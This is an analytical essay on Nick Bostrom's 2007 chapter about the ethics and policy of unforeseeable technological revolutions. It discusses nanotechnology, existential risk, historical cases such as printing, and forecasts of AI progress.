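# Nick Bostrom's "Technological Revolutions: Ethics and Policy in the Dark" (2007)

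## Nanotechnology, existential risk and the origin of the chapter

"Technological Revolutions: Ethics and Policy in the Dark" is a book chapter by the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University. It came out in 2007 in *Nanoscale*, a collection of essays on nanotechnology and society. Bostrom asks how anyone can judge a new technology morally when it may transform society in ways nobody can foresee, and what policy makes sense under that much ignorance.

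Bostrom calls such a transformation a technological revolution, meaning a dramatic social change that a new technology brings about fairly quickly. The reference entry *Technological Revolution* on the online forum LessWrong gives farming, printing with movable type, the atomic bomb and the Internet as examples. In the abstract of *Technological Revolutions* (2007), Bostrom gives three reasons why it is hard to judge a revolution in its early stages: its long-term effects are unpredictable, the role of human choice in bringing it about is unclear, and it changes culture, and perhaps human nature, along with material conditions. If a technology changes what people want, people who later look back on it will judge it by standards it helped to form, so it isn't obvious that their approval should settle whether the change was good.

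Bostrom had put the problem more personally a year earlier, in a short précis, *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006). He asked what an inventor, funder, regulator or voter is morally required to do, and what they are merely permitted to do, when they are involved in something that may become a technological revolution. He complained that applied ethicists had written at length about war, abortion and the duties of doctors but had "precious little to say" about technological revolutions, although arguably nothing else that humans do has such wide consequences. This is a fair description of what most ethicists were working on, but it is a bit too sweeping, because the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas had devoted a book, *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), to the ethics of technologies with remote effects.

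### Two things called nanotechnology

In the early 2000s people used the word "nanotechnology" for two very different things, and much of the writing on its ethics shifted between the two. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, a sceptical 2007 essay in the magazine The New Atlantis, clearly distinguishes them.

One was the making of nanomaterials, essentially a branch of materials science. Researchers looked for uses for very small particles and engineered new materials from them, and some of the results were already on sale as cosmetics, stain-resistant clothes and antibacterial food containers. The funding went to this kind of work, with the United States government spending about $1.4 billion a year on it through its National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinated research across more than a dozen federal agencies.

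The other was molecular nanotechnology, also called molecular manufacturing, which would build objects from the bottom up by placing atoms precisely. The American engineer Eric Drexler first described it in detail in the 1980s. A factory the size of a microwave oven would turn raw material into a laptop computer. Tiny machines would repair damaged cells in the body, and others might be enormously powerful weapons. A scenario in *Policy and Prospects*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and colleagues founded in 1986, shows why enthusiasts expected a revolution. Assemblers in Japan start by making molecular devices that are useful even at a hundred dollars per molecule. Planned successors would make them for less than a trillionth of a dollar. The long-term aim is to produce almost anything cheaply from common materials, which would transform trade, work and war if it ever worked.

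This nanotechnology did not exist, but a small group of researchers was studying it with calculations and computer models. The New Atlantis noted that it had received no federal research money, although a National Research Council report of late 2006 had recommended some experiments.

The two kinds of nanotechnology raised different questions. Nanomaterials raised questions about safety, of a sort that regulators already knew. Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, reported in 2002 that in a field with more than 12,000 citations a year her team had found no toxicology studies of synthetic nanomaterials at all. Dozens of studies followed, among them one in which buckyballs, a man-made form of carbon, appeared to damage the brains of fish. The Environmental Protection Agency announced that it could regulate a Samsung washing machine as a pesticide, because Samsung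 claimed that the silver ions it released killed bacteria. (Samsung could have escaped the rule by dropping the claim from its advertising and leaving the machine as it was.)

A washing machine of this kind doesn't change the human condition. The argument in Bostrom's précis depends on nanotechnology being something that "will eventually amount to a technological revolution", and molecular nanotechnology is the kind that could plausibly do so. So his interest was mostly in the speculative side of the field, which made the chapter a slightly odd fit for *Nanoscale*. The table of contents on Powell's page for the book lists chapters on nanoparticles in consumer products, patenting trends and the European approach to regulation.

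### Why governments paid for ethics

ELSI research studies the ethical, legal and social implications of a technology, and the bodies that fund the technology often fund this research too. The label comes from the Human Genome Project, whose American funders set aside 3 to 5 per cent of the annual budget for such work. In 2003 Congress applied the same arrangement to nanotechnology, passing a law that required part of the federal nanotechnology budget to go to research centres on "societal, ethical, and environmental concerns". The two main recipients were centres at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and at Arizona State University. The concerns listed in the law included the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", a phrase quoted in The New Atlantis. Congress had thus taken up part of the larger vision of nanotechnology, even though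 the money went to materials science.

Legislators had more than one motive. Many assumed that the technology would raise new moral problems and wanted someone to think about these early. European consumers had also rejected genetically modified food. Business leaders feared the same for nanotechnology, and a visible programme of ethical study looked like a way to prevent it. The publisher of *Nanoscale* says openly, in a description that Powell's reproduces, that understanding the broad implications of nanotechnology "will advance its acceptance and success". These motives are in tension, because someone paid to find out whether a technology is a good idea has to be free to conclude that it isn't, and that conclusion would not help a programme designed to win acceptance.

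In *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions*, Bostrom asked whether ELSI research would produce important findings or affect policy or attitudes, and whether any such effects would be for the better. He answered that it was too early to tell. He suggested that anyone attempting the ethics of nanotechnology should first look at how such an exercise would have fared in earlier revolutions.

The New Atlantis was much harsher. It argued that no field had ever faced such intense scrutiny so prematurely. When bioethics began in earnest in the 1960s, medicine was ancient and modern biotechnology was decades old, so bioethicists had something definite to examine. The would-be ethicists of nanotechnology were mostly examining hypothetical consequences of machines that might prove impossible. This is a serious objection to Bostrom's project as well, since he was writing about revolutions that had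 not happened. But the same essay also quotes the contrary complaint. Ira Bennett and Daniel Sarewitz, two scholars at Arizona State University, argued in 2006 that nanotechnology had a fifteen-year head start on serious thinking about how to govern it, which left people like themselves merely reacting. The two complaints can both be right, in which case there may be no good time to start, because ethicists who begin early know too little about the technology, and by the time they know more, the main decisions have already been made.

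### The alarm over extinction

The prospect of self-copying machines had frightened people more than toxic particles. In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together, because all of them might produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying machine or organism can spread from a single release. Joy also argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and the resources of a state, whereas the new technologies would require mainly knowledge, so small groups or even individuals could do harm on a vast scale. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up development of the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

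Opponents of technology had said similar things for years, but Joy's essay carried weight because he had helped build the computer industry. Seven years later, the editors of *Nanoethics* placed it near the front of their anthology.

Bostrom made the worry more precise in his 2002 paper "Existential Risks", which defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Under this definition, a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count even if everyone survived. A war that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation later recovered.

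The concept rests on a simple way of sorting risks, which Bostrom repeated in a 2006 talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. According to the transcript in IEET's *Bostrom Talk on X-Risk and AI Transcribed* (2007), he described a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each one) and its probability. In the 2002 paper, a stolen car is personal in scope and endurable in intensity, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom argued that humanity's usual method of suffering a disaster and learning from it is useless against them, because humanity would not get a second try.

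Bostrom listed ways in which intelligent life on Earth might end suddenly, roughly from most to least probable, and put the deliberate misuse of molecular nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war. In the same paper, he first proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent. This was a personal judgement, not a calculation. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) reviewed several alarming estimates, including his own, and conceded that there was a reason to discount them, since people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. He still found it unsettling that the people who had studied the question agreed that the risk was serious. This selection effect makes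 their agreement weaker evidence than it looks, but it still seems to be some evidence.

Bostrom had also been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s, and in 2003 he published a paper on its ethics, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". There he defined a superintelligence as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A program that only plays chess does not qualify. In the abstract to the paper's 2006 printing, he called superintelligence the most important invention anyone would ever make, because it would do research itself and so bring explosive progress in every other field. It might also surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning. On his website Bostrom now describes the paper as "Some cursory notes; not very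 in-depth." The idea still bears directly on the chapter's problem, because if one invention can speed up all the others, a forecast about any of them depends on when that invention arrives.

### Oxford and the several versions of the text

Bostrom was well placed to write about all this. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he taught a new course on the ethics and policy of new technologies at Yale in 2002 and moved to Oxford on a research fellowship in 2003. In 2005 he became founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied humanity's long-term prospects, and he led it until it closed in April 2024. The précis and the chapter both date from the institute's first two years, when it was modest compared with what it became. It received £309,000 from the Oxford Martin School for 2009 to 2011 and £13.2 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, an American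 funder, for 2018 to 2023.

The précis, *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions*, appeared first, in the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions* in May 2006. The institute lists it in volume 2, issue 1b, but a reprint on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website gives the issue as 2. John Wiley then published the full chapter in *Nanoscale*. The bookseller Schweitzer Online dates the hardback to 31 August 2007. The editors, Nigel Cameron and M. Ellen Mitchell, both worked at the Illinois Institute of Technology's Center on Nanotechnology and Society, and they made Bostrom's essay the tenth of twenty-four chapters.

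The chapter's page numbers differ between sources. Bostrom's website lists pages 129 to 156, but his curriculum vitae and Oxford's repository record of *Technological Revolutions*, which marks it as peer reviewed, both list 152 as the last page.

Bostrom's curriculum vitae also includes a reprint of the text, with a new foreword, in *On Wisdom*, a volume that the philosopher Julian Savulescu edited for the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The institute's listing of *Technological Revolutions* names the same editor and centre but has the book's title as *Ethics of East and West: How They Contribute to the Quest for Wisdom*, so one of the two may be a working title. Another reprint appeared in 2012 in the anthology series *Death and Anti-Death*.

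In 2007 Wiley also published a closely related chapter, *Technological Revolutions and the Problem of Prediction*, in the *Nanoethics* anthology that reprinted Joy's essay. The institute lists it as a separate eighteen-page publication, but PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, treats it and the *Nanoscale* chapter as versions of one work. Its title emphasises prediction, the first of the three difficulties in the *Nanoscale* abstract.

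## Why the long-term effects of a technology are hard to foresee

In *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions*, Bostrom complains that moral philosophers had hardly written about technological revolutions. He gives four examples they had neglected: farming, printing, the atomic bomb and the Internet. He describes how each led to effects far removed from its beginnings.

Some eleven thousand years ago, people around Mesopotamia took up farming. Their population grew rapidly, although at least initially they ate and lived worse than hunter-gatherers had, and the denser population eventually developed culture and technology much faster. According to Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity*, about 5 million people were alive 10,000 years ago and about 200 million by the year 1. Whether farming was a good idea depends on how long a period one considers. A careful observer who compared the first farmers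 with their grandparents would probably have advised against farming, and that advice would have seemed right for a very long time.

The atomic bomb grew out of physics research that nobody had done to build a weapon. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The United States later raced to build the bomb before Hitler could, and dropped two on Japan in 1945.

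Bostrom traces the Internet to the Soviet satellite Sputnik 1, whose launch in 1957 alarmed the American government into founding the military research agency now known as DARPA. He writes that the agency began developing a network that could survive a nuclear attack, which is a popular but mostly wrong account. The network's builders mainly wanted researchers at different sites to share scarce computers. Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had worked separately on networks that could survive a nuclear attack. The correction doesn't weaken Bostrom's example, because knowing either aim would not have helped anyone much to predict social media.

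### Today's methods applied to an old revolution

Bostrom uses these cases to ask what conscientious people would have foreseen at the start of an earlier revolution, knowing only what anyone knew then. He supposes that they used the same moral principles and methods of impact assessment that people now apply to nanotechnology. If they would still have missed most of what turned out to matter, and if assessors today are in much the same position, then today's reports deserve less confidence than their authors are likely to place in them.

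Bostrom names five kinds of effect that assessors might overlook: a technology can change culture, geopolitical strategy and the balance of power, what people want, and the size and make-up of the population, and it can make further technologies possible. He thinks the further technologies are perhaps the most important. They are also the hardest to handle, because an assessor would have to assess each later technology too, and then whatever that one led to. Farming, for example, made cities and writing possible, and eventually all the other developments on his list of technological revolutions.

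Someone who learns that assessors usually miss a technology's largest effects has reason to hold their view of nanotechnology less firmly, but not to think better or worse of it.

Nobody has run the comparison, so the claim about what the imaginary assessors would have missed is a judgement about history. It also depends on the choice of examples. Bostrom picked four technologies that changed the world, and almost any early assessment of those will look too timid. Technologies that people expected to change the world but that didn't would have given him a different impression. Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg (2015), in *1957*, looked back at what people expected in the year of Sputnik. Ford announced a nuclear-powered concept car a few months later, and almost everyone who wrote about space predicted that humans would colonise it. Astronauts reached the Moon only twelve years after the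 first satellite, but stopped going a few years later. Sandberg writes that space technology went "both faster and slower than expected". His cases are another reason for modesty, but they also show that assessors can be too excited as easily as too timid.

### What an adviser could have known about printing in 1450

Bostrom credits Gutenberg's printing press with a major part in the Renaissance, the Reformation and the scientific revolution, and with helping to bring about mass literacy. He adds that a few hundred years later, an improved version of the press printed copies of *Mein Kampf*.

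An adviser asked around 1450 to judge the printing press for the Archbishop of Mainz, Gutenberg's city, could have foreseen a fair amount. A scribe might need a year or more to copy a Bible, so a workshop that could produce well over a hundred in one run would make books much cheaper and eventually put scribes out of work. A printer would repeat every mistake in every copy, but could also correct a page once for all of them. The Church looked like a good customer. Some of the first things printed in Mainz, in 1454 and 1455, were indulgences, the certificates by which the Church remitted punishment for sins, often in return for money.

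A well-informed adviser in 1450 could have gone further and correctly predicted that cheap printing would make heresy harder to suppress. In the previous half-century, the Church had struggled to suppress the followers of John Wycliffe in England and Jan Hus in Bohemia, who spread their doctrines in handwritten copies. The adviser could have reasoned that a press would have helped them.

Nobody at the time could have forecast that in 1517 Martin Luther, a professor at a university that had not yet been founded, would attack the sale of indulgences, that printers would spread his theses across Germany, and that much of northern Europe would leave the Roman Church. These events depended too much on Luther himself and on the princes who protected him. People who could own a Bible in their own language also came to think that they ought to read it for themselves, a change in preferences that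 the adviser would have had trouble imagining, let alone approving.

The scientific revolution was even harder to foresee. Printed tables and diagrams let astronomers in different cities work from identical copies, and Copernicus published in 1543. But the adviser had no notion of a science that accumulates in this way and so could not have listed it even as an unlikely effect, which is a worse kind of ignorance than not knowing the odds.

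Better foresight would not settle how much of a technology's later effects to attribute to its inventor. Even with five centuries of hindsight, it is unclear how much of the harm done by a printed book such as *Mein Kampf* should be attributed to Gutenberg. If all of it should, then so should nearly everything good that anyone has learned from print, and the total becomes too large to help someone decide whether to fund a printing workshop.

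### What ethics research can still do

Bostrom's abstract lists two difficulties besides unpredictability. The role of human choice is unclear, which affects whether an assessment can change anything, and technological revolutions can reshape culture and perhaps human nature. Future technologies might differ from all four of his examples by changing human nature. Earlier revolutions, as the LessWrong entry points out, changed how people dealt with the natural world but left people themselves much the same, whereas a later one might alter lifespan, memory, intelligence or mood. An assessor would then have to forecast what future people will value as well as what will happen to them. *Forecasting Ethics and the Ethics of Forecasting*, which uses nanotechnology as its case, argues that the values and choices of future generations are essentially unknowable. This seems too strong as a general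 rule. A citizen of Mainz in 1450 wanted children who survived, enough to eat and no war, and would understand most of what parents want now. But these wishes may have lasted because human nature did, and a future technology might change that.

LessWrong also summarises Bostrom's account of how ELSI research began. Since the Enlightenment, people had believed that science needed freedom from society's moral judgement to develop. More theorists doubted this as the damage from some technologies became obvious, and bioethics, computer ethics, neuroethics and nanoethics followed.

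If the argument from past revolutions is right, researchers in these fields can't predict whether a technology will be good for the world, even if that is what their funders would like most. In *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions*, Bostrom has more modest hopes. Studying earlier revolutions might make researchers humbler about prediction, help them notice kinds of effect they would otherwise overlook, and give them a more realistic idea of how a person or group can push events in a predictably good direction. They might also study how a society gathers information, decides on regulation and funding, and carries out its decisions.

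Improving institutions is probably Bostrom's most useful suggestion, since better institutions help with surprises as well as with things that somebody foresaw. It has limits, though. In the mid-1480s Berthold von Henneberg, Archbishop of Mainz, noticed what printers were doing and ordered that books translated into German get official approval before anyone printed them. He had good information and acted on it, but the Reformation still came, and many people now would say he was on the wrong side.

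### Between exact knowledge and no clue

Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz drew a more radical conclusion from the failures of prediction. In a 2001 paper on nanotechnology and society, they argued that predictability is "irrelevant" to preparing for the future. They thought a society needs a base of knowledge, an ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present and institutions that can adapt in time.

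In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom replies that every item on Crow and Sarewitz's list relies on prediction. Learning from experience helps only if the future resembles the past in the relevant way, and choosing a resilient institution means predicting which institutions will hold up. He is right, strictly speaking, but the reply is a little unfair. By his own account, even lifting a glass to drink involves a prediction, and Crow and Sarewitz were surely not objecting to that. His better point is that there may be traps that people can avoid only by seeing them in advance. Adapting quickly can't help after a disaster that leaves no survivors, which is the kind Bostrom was worried about.

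The same reply also limits how far Bostrom's own argument can go. Inferring from printing and farming that today's assessors will miss the main effects of nanotechnology is itself a prediction based on past experience. If nothing about the future were predictable, the failures of past assessors would give no reason to expect present ones to fail, and the argument for modesty would fail along with the forecasts.

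Bostrom treats predictability as a matter of degree. A forecaster knows something about the future if she can rule out one scenario or show that some probabilities are less reasonable than others. Distant events are not always harder to predict than near ones. People may not know where a traveller will be an hour into a journey but still know where she will be after five. Bostrom writes that there is a vast gulf between knowing exactly what will happen and having no clue, and that "our actual epistemic location is some offshore place in that gulf". On this view, the adviser in Mainz also had partial knowledge, because he could make a sound forecast about heresy but could not predict Luther.

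*Forecasting Ethics and the Ethics of Forecasting* contains a moral version of the radical view, that nobody can have a duty to anticipate how present changes will turn out because nobody can know. The premise rules out a duty to predict correctly, but not a duty to think about what might happen. For example, a parent who can't know whether a toddler will fall down the stairs should still put up a gate.

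### Nanotechnology and AI after 2007

Molecular nanotechnology and advanced AI were both speculative when the chapter came out, and they have since developed very differently. Drexler argued that one can work out what a technology could do without foreseeing the path of scientific discovery. His method, theoretical applied science, uses computer simulation and established physical law to study systems that nobody can build yet. Bostrom thought it was arguably the best method available for such questions, but he conceded in a note that a considerable amount of this work had not led to a consensus that molecular nanotechnology was feasible. Nearly twenty years later, nobody has built a desktop molecular factory. Drexler may still be right about what is physically possible, and because his method doesn't predict when a technology will arrive, the delay can't easily prove him wrong. Simpler nanomaterials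 have meanwhile succeeded in a way that few people had in mind in 2007, as tiny particles of fat that carry the active ingredient of several Covid-19 vaccines.

By 2007, predictions about AI had a poor record. Bostrom observed in another note that the expected date of the singularity, an abrupt transformation that many expect superintelligence to bring, had receded by roughly a year per year. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good expected it before 2000, in 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge expected it before 2023, and in 2005 Ray Kurzweil expected it by 2045. Each put it within 30 to 40 years. A sensible reader of that note might well have concluded that AI was the safer of the two technologies to ignore.

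Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred, above all in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had put the chance of this happening by the end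 of 2027 at 7 per cent.

Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP so far. This need not contradict Bostrom's view that capabilities are easier to foresee than their uses. He meant which capabilities people will eventually have, not when they will have them, and it is fairly easy to predict correctly that the economy won't change much in two years.

Detailed forecasts haven't always failed either. In the spring of 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a month-by-month scenario called *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that its quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, later revised to 75, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. They were grading their own work after less than a year, but the result is respectable for such a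 specific forecast.

In November 2026 the same group estimated, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026), that AI was already speeding up progress at the company Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. This was a surprise, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by that month at under 4 per cent. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Several simple extrapolations point to similar dates, but these draw heavily on data about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

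The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives dates about twenty years later. Its panel forecast when AI would beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) said 2047. The milestones differ somewhat, and the panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics, but neither fact seems enough to explain a twenty-year gap. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated AI more than any other expert group, which is a reason to move their date earlier, though a good record over eighteen months is weak evidence about 2047.

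Individual forecasters have also changed their minds in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* shows that Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. This is roughly how a reasonable forecaster should behave. Anyone who can tell that next year's estimate will be later than this year's should change this year's estimate now, so a steady drift, like the one in Bostrom's note, is more worrying. Bostrom gives no date on his home page, where he describes the birth of superintelligence as "presumably not very far off", which is about as precise as his argument allows.

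## Whether to support a technology, and which arguments should count

Even a funder who could foresee every effect of a new technology would need to know how much the technology depends on her funding, because someone else may fund it if she refuses. Bostrom lists this difficulty about human choice in his abstract. Thousands of people contribute to a technological revolution, most of them while pursuing other goals, and it is unclear how much any one of them can change.

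Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, whatever people choose. If it were completely true, there would be little point in advising inventors or voters. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom takes a weaker view. He thinks technological capability largely sets the rules by which societies operate, but he allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or a slow trickle of invention might take its place. There may also be forks at which history could go either way. On this view people's choices matter, though often not in the way they suppose.

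### What a grant changes

For example, suppose a medical technology that saves 100,000 lives a year will arrive in year 18 if a foundation pays for research and in year 20 if it doesn't. By year 100, the technology will have saved 8.2 million lives with the grant and 8 million without it, so the grant is responsible for saving only 200,000 of the 8.2 million.

The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose that regulators can't have safeguards ready before year 19, and that if the technology arrives before then, the chance of an accident that would kill 50 million people rises by half a percentage point. This adds 250,000 expected deaths, more than the lives the grant saves. The foundation is responsible only for this added risk, since most of the technology's dangers were coming anyway. So hastening a technology can be a mistake even if the technology is very good overall. The grant may also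 change who builds the technology, and having it built by a team that publishes its safety data may be worth more than getting it two years sooner.

All this assumes that the technology is certain to come. If there is a 5 per cent chance that nobody will ever build it without the grant, the expected number of lives saved without the grant falls to 7.6 million, and the number credited to the grant triples from 200,000 to 600,000. If the technology instead killed 100,000 people a year, the same doubt would triple the blame, so a funder who says that "it will come anyway" should be very sure of it.

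Whether refusing to support a technology would make a difference also depends on who is refusing. If ten foundations could each pay for the research, one foundation's refusal would change almost nothing, though all ten together could stop the work. A government negotiating a treaty with every other country that could build the technology is in a position much closer to that of all ten foundations acting together.

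Some philosophers deny that responsibility depends only on the difference one makes. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job and the weapons will come sooner. Williams thought that George could still rightly refuse, because his own actions have a special importance for him. In a somewhat similar real case, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb. His departure hardly delayed the American bomb, but it would be odd to conclude that he might just as well have stayed.

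### The technology completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, which he circulated as a draft in 2007, Bostrom gives a more careful version of the idea that technologies will be developed anyway. His technology completion conjecture is that unless research and development effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical law and the materials available.

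Bostrom has two reasons for thinking that neglected capabilities will still arrive. Another technology may provide the same capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Automatic calculation, for example, arrived by an indirect route. The British government may have delayed it by giving up on Charles Babbage's first calculating engine in 1842, after spending about £17,000. The Science Museum in London built the calculating part of one of his later designs in 1991, and it worked, but by then electronic computers had been doing the same job for about half a century.

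The conjecture doesn't imply that people will build every possible machine, which would be impossible because even fairly simple parts can be combined in more ways than anyone could ever try. It also doesn't imply that people will use a capability once they have it. Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if some capability is physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of work, or if people never develop a technology they could develop, even though research continues elsewhere.

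Supporters of a ban hope for the second possibility. Hughes (2007) recounts in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Bill Joy's call for relinquishment alerted many watchdog groups to the danger, and that one of them, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until scientists had dealt with safety issues. Governments ignored this, but they have restrained other technologies. They agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 and blinding laser weapons in 1995. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, most of his colleagues were appalled, and a court later sent him to prison.

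These cases are evidence against strong determinism, but weaker evidence against the conjecture, because a ban often stops people from using a capability without stopping them from acquiring it. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Cloning supports Bostrom even more strongly. Researchers made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013 and announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so people have come closer to being able to clone a person but still haven't done it.

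The conjecture also sets no deadline for a technology's development, so even a ban that held for two centuries would not refute it. Most people who want a ban would be very happy with one that lasted that long. Even if the conjecture is true, it could be of very little help to a foundation deciding about the next twenty years.

Confusing the long run with the near future is also convenient for people seeking funding. Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, argues that enthusiasts for nanotechnology often call it inevitable when someone wants to restrict it and precarious when someone wants to cut its budget. Bostrom's conjecture offers them a partial defence, because a technology can be inevitable in the long run even if its progress this decade depends on this year's grants. But they should then accept that a restriction could delay it too.

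### Arguments about how other people will respond

A strategic consideration is a reason for or against supporting a technology that depends on how other people will respond. The atomic bomb is the classic case. Many of the scientists who built it hated the idea of such a weapon but feared that Hitler would get one first. Germany never came close, but another rival, the Soviet Union, tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

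Strategic considerations can become much more convoluted. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets out a seven-step argument about an unnamed technology X. The risks of X are great, so people need a long time to prepare. They won't prepare seriously until society takes X seriously, which won't happen until a large research effort is under way. The earlier that effort starts, the less advanced the existing technology will be, so the effort will take longer to succeed and leave more time to prepare. The conclusion is that people who fear X should immediately start a large project to build it.

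Each step is fairly plausible, but the conclusion is alarming. One weakness is that a large project creates jobs, and the people who hold them will probably resist slowing down. Another is that the project might bring X sooner. An opponent could also change one or two of the guesses about public opinion and argue with equal confidence for doing nothing. The argument also works poorly in public, since a government can hardly announce that it is building something to frighten its citizens into preparing for it.

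Simpler arguments of this kind turn up in nearly every dispute about technology. In 2007 Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip, two scholars in the Netherlands, published a catalogue of the stock arguments about new and emerging science. Promoters promise benefits, and critics doubt the promises or point to side effects. If critics object on principle, promoters reply that the technology is inevitable, that it continues what people have always done, or that people will get used to it. Critics may answer that this is how a slippery slope works. The same arguments tend to draw the same replies, whether the subject is stem cells, genetically modified crops or nanotechnology.

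If people say "someone else will do it" about every technology, hearing it about a particular one is hardly evidence that it's true. But the claim can still be true, as the Soviet test showed, and the only way to find out is to look at the facts about the technology and the rival in question.

### Ad hominem arguments and the limits of debate

The last two parts of Bostrom's chapter discuss limiting and expanding the scope of deliberation. Limiting a debate can mean leaving out even relevant considerations. Scientists already do this through their convention against ad hominem arguments, which judge a claim by the person who makes it.

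The usual justification for ignoring who makes a claim is that the claim is true or false whoever makes it. Bostrom accepts this as a narrow point about logic, but thinks it leaves out how scientists come to believe things. No scientist checks all the primary evidence. They take most of it on trust from textbooks, articles and "informal conversations around the coffee machine", so they have to judge how reliable their sources are. They can sensibly consider who paid for the work, what the author's career depends on, and how honest and competent she is.

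Simple arithmetic supports Bostrom. Suppose a reader thinks a new nanoparticle is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. Suppose also that independent laboratories report "harmless" for 90 per cent of harmless particles and 20 per cent of harmful ones, while manufacturers' laboratories do so for 95 and 60 per cent. After a report of "harmless", the reader should be 82 per cent confident that the particle is harmless if the laboratory is independent, but only 61 per cent confident if it is the manufacturer's. These figures are invented, but they show why it is not a fallacy to consider who ran the test.

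Bostrom suggests that so many people support the rule against ad hominem arguments because they have learned from experience how easily people abuse them. Where anyone may use them freely, discussions tend to turn into personal feuds and people stop reasoning together. "Ad hominem arguments bring out our inner Neanderthal," he writes. The rule therefore excludes some good evidence to protect the discussion, much as an American judge may keep relevant evidence from a jury if it would prejudice the jurors far more than it informed them. Sometimes readers can have such evidence without a quarrel about it, as when scientific journals ask authors to declare who funded them.

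Strategic considerations seem to be a natural candidate for similar treatment. They can be very important, but they are easy to abuse. A company that wants to build something dangerous can always say that a less scrupulous rival would build it otherwise, and outsiders can seldom check. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks there may be a moral case for playing down this kind of second-guessing, because people who try to outwit one another waste a lot of effort and make it harder for anyone to know what others really think.

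A complete ban on these arguments would go too far, though. Officials would still weigh them in private, where nobody could correct them, and a foundation that never heard that someone else would do the work might wrongly believe that its refusal had stopped a technology. It seems better to allow the arguments but ask anyone who uses them to name the rival, say how far along it is, and explain how they know.

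### Nordmann's case against speculative ethics

Ethicists could also narrow the debate by subject, leaving out technologies that don't exist yet. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, argues for something close to this in *If and Then* (2007). He mainly attacks writing about human enhancement, but his examples include molecular manufacturing.

Nordmann objects to sentences that start with an "if", such as "if molecular manufacturing were achievable within 20 to 50 years", and end with a demand, such as that people must now prepare for global abundance. The technology is only a possibility at the start of the sentence but is assumed to be coming by the end, a mistake he calls foreshortening the conditional. One of his examples is Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who saw no difference between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating ageing. If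 doctors could stop ageing, withholding the treatment might be a kind of killing, but it doesn't follow that people who doubt today's research are complicit in any deaths.

Nordmann compares this with the claim that the Netherlands will be under water in a few decades if global warming continues. People who hear that claim ask whether the warming will continue and whether anyone can stop it. These are questions about the present, and speculative ethicists tend to skip them. He also thinks ethical concern is scarce, so people who devote it to incredible futures have less for the technologies that are already changing the world.

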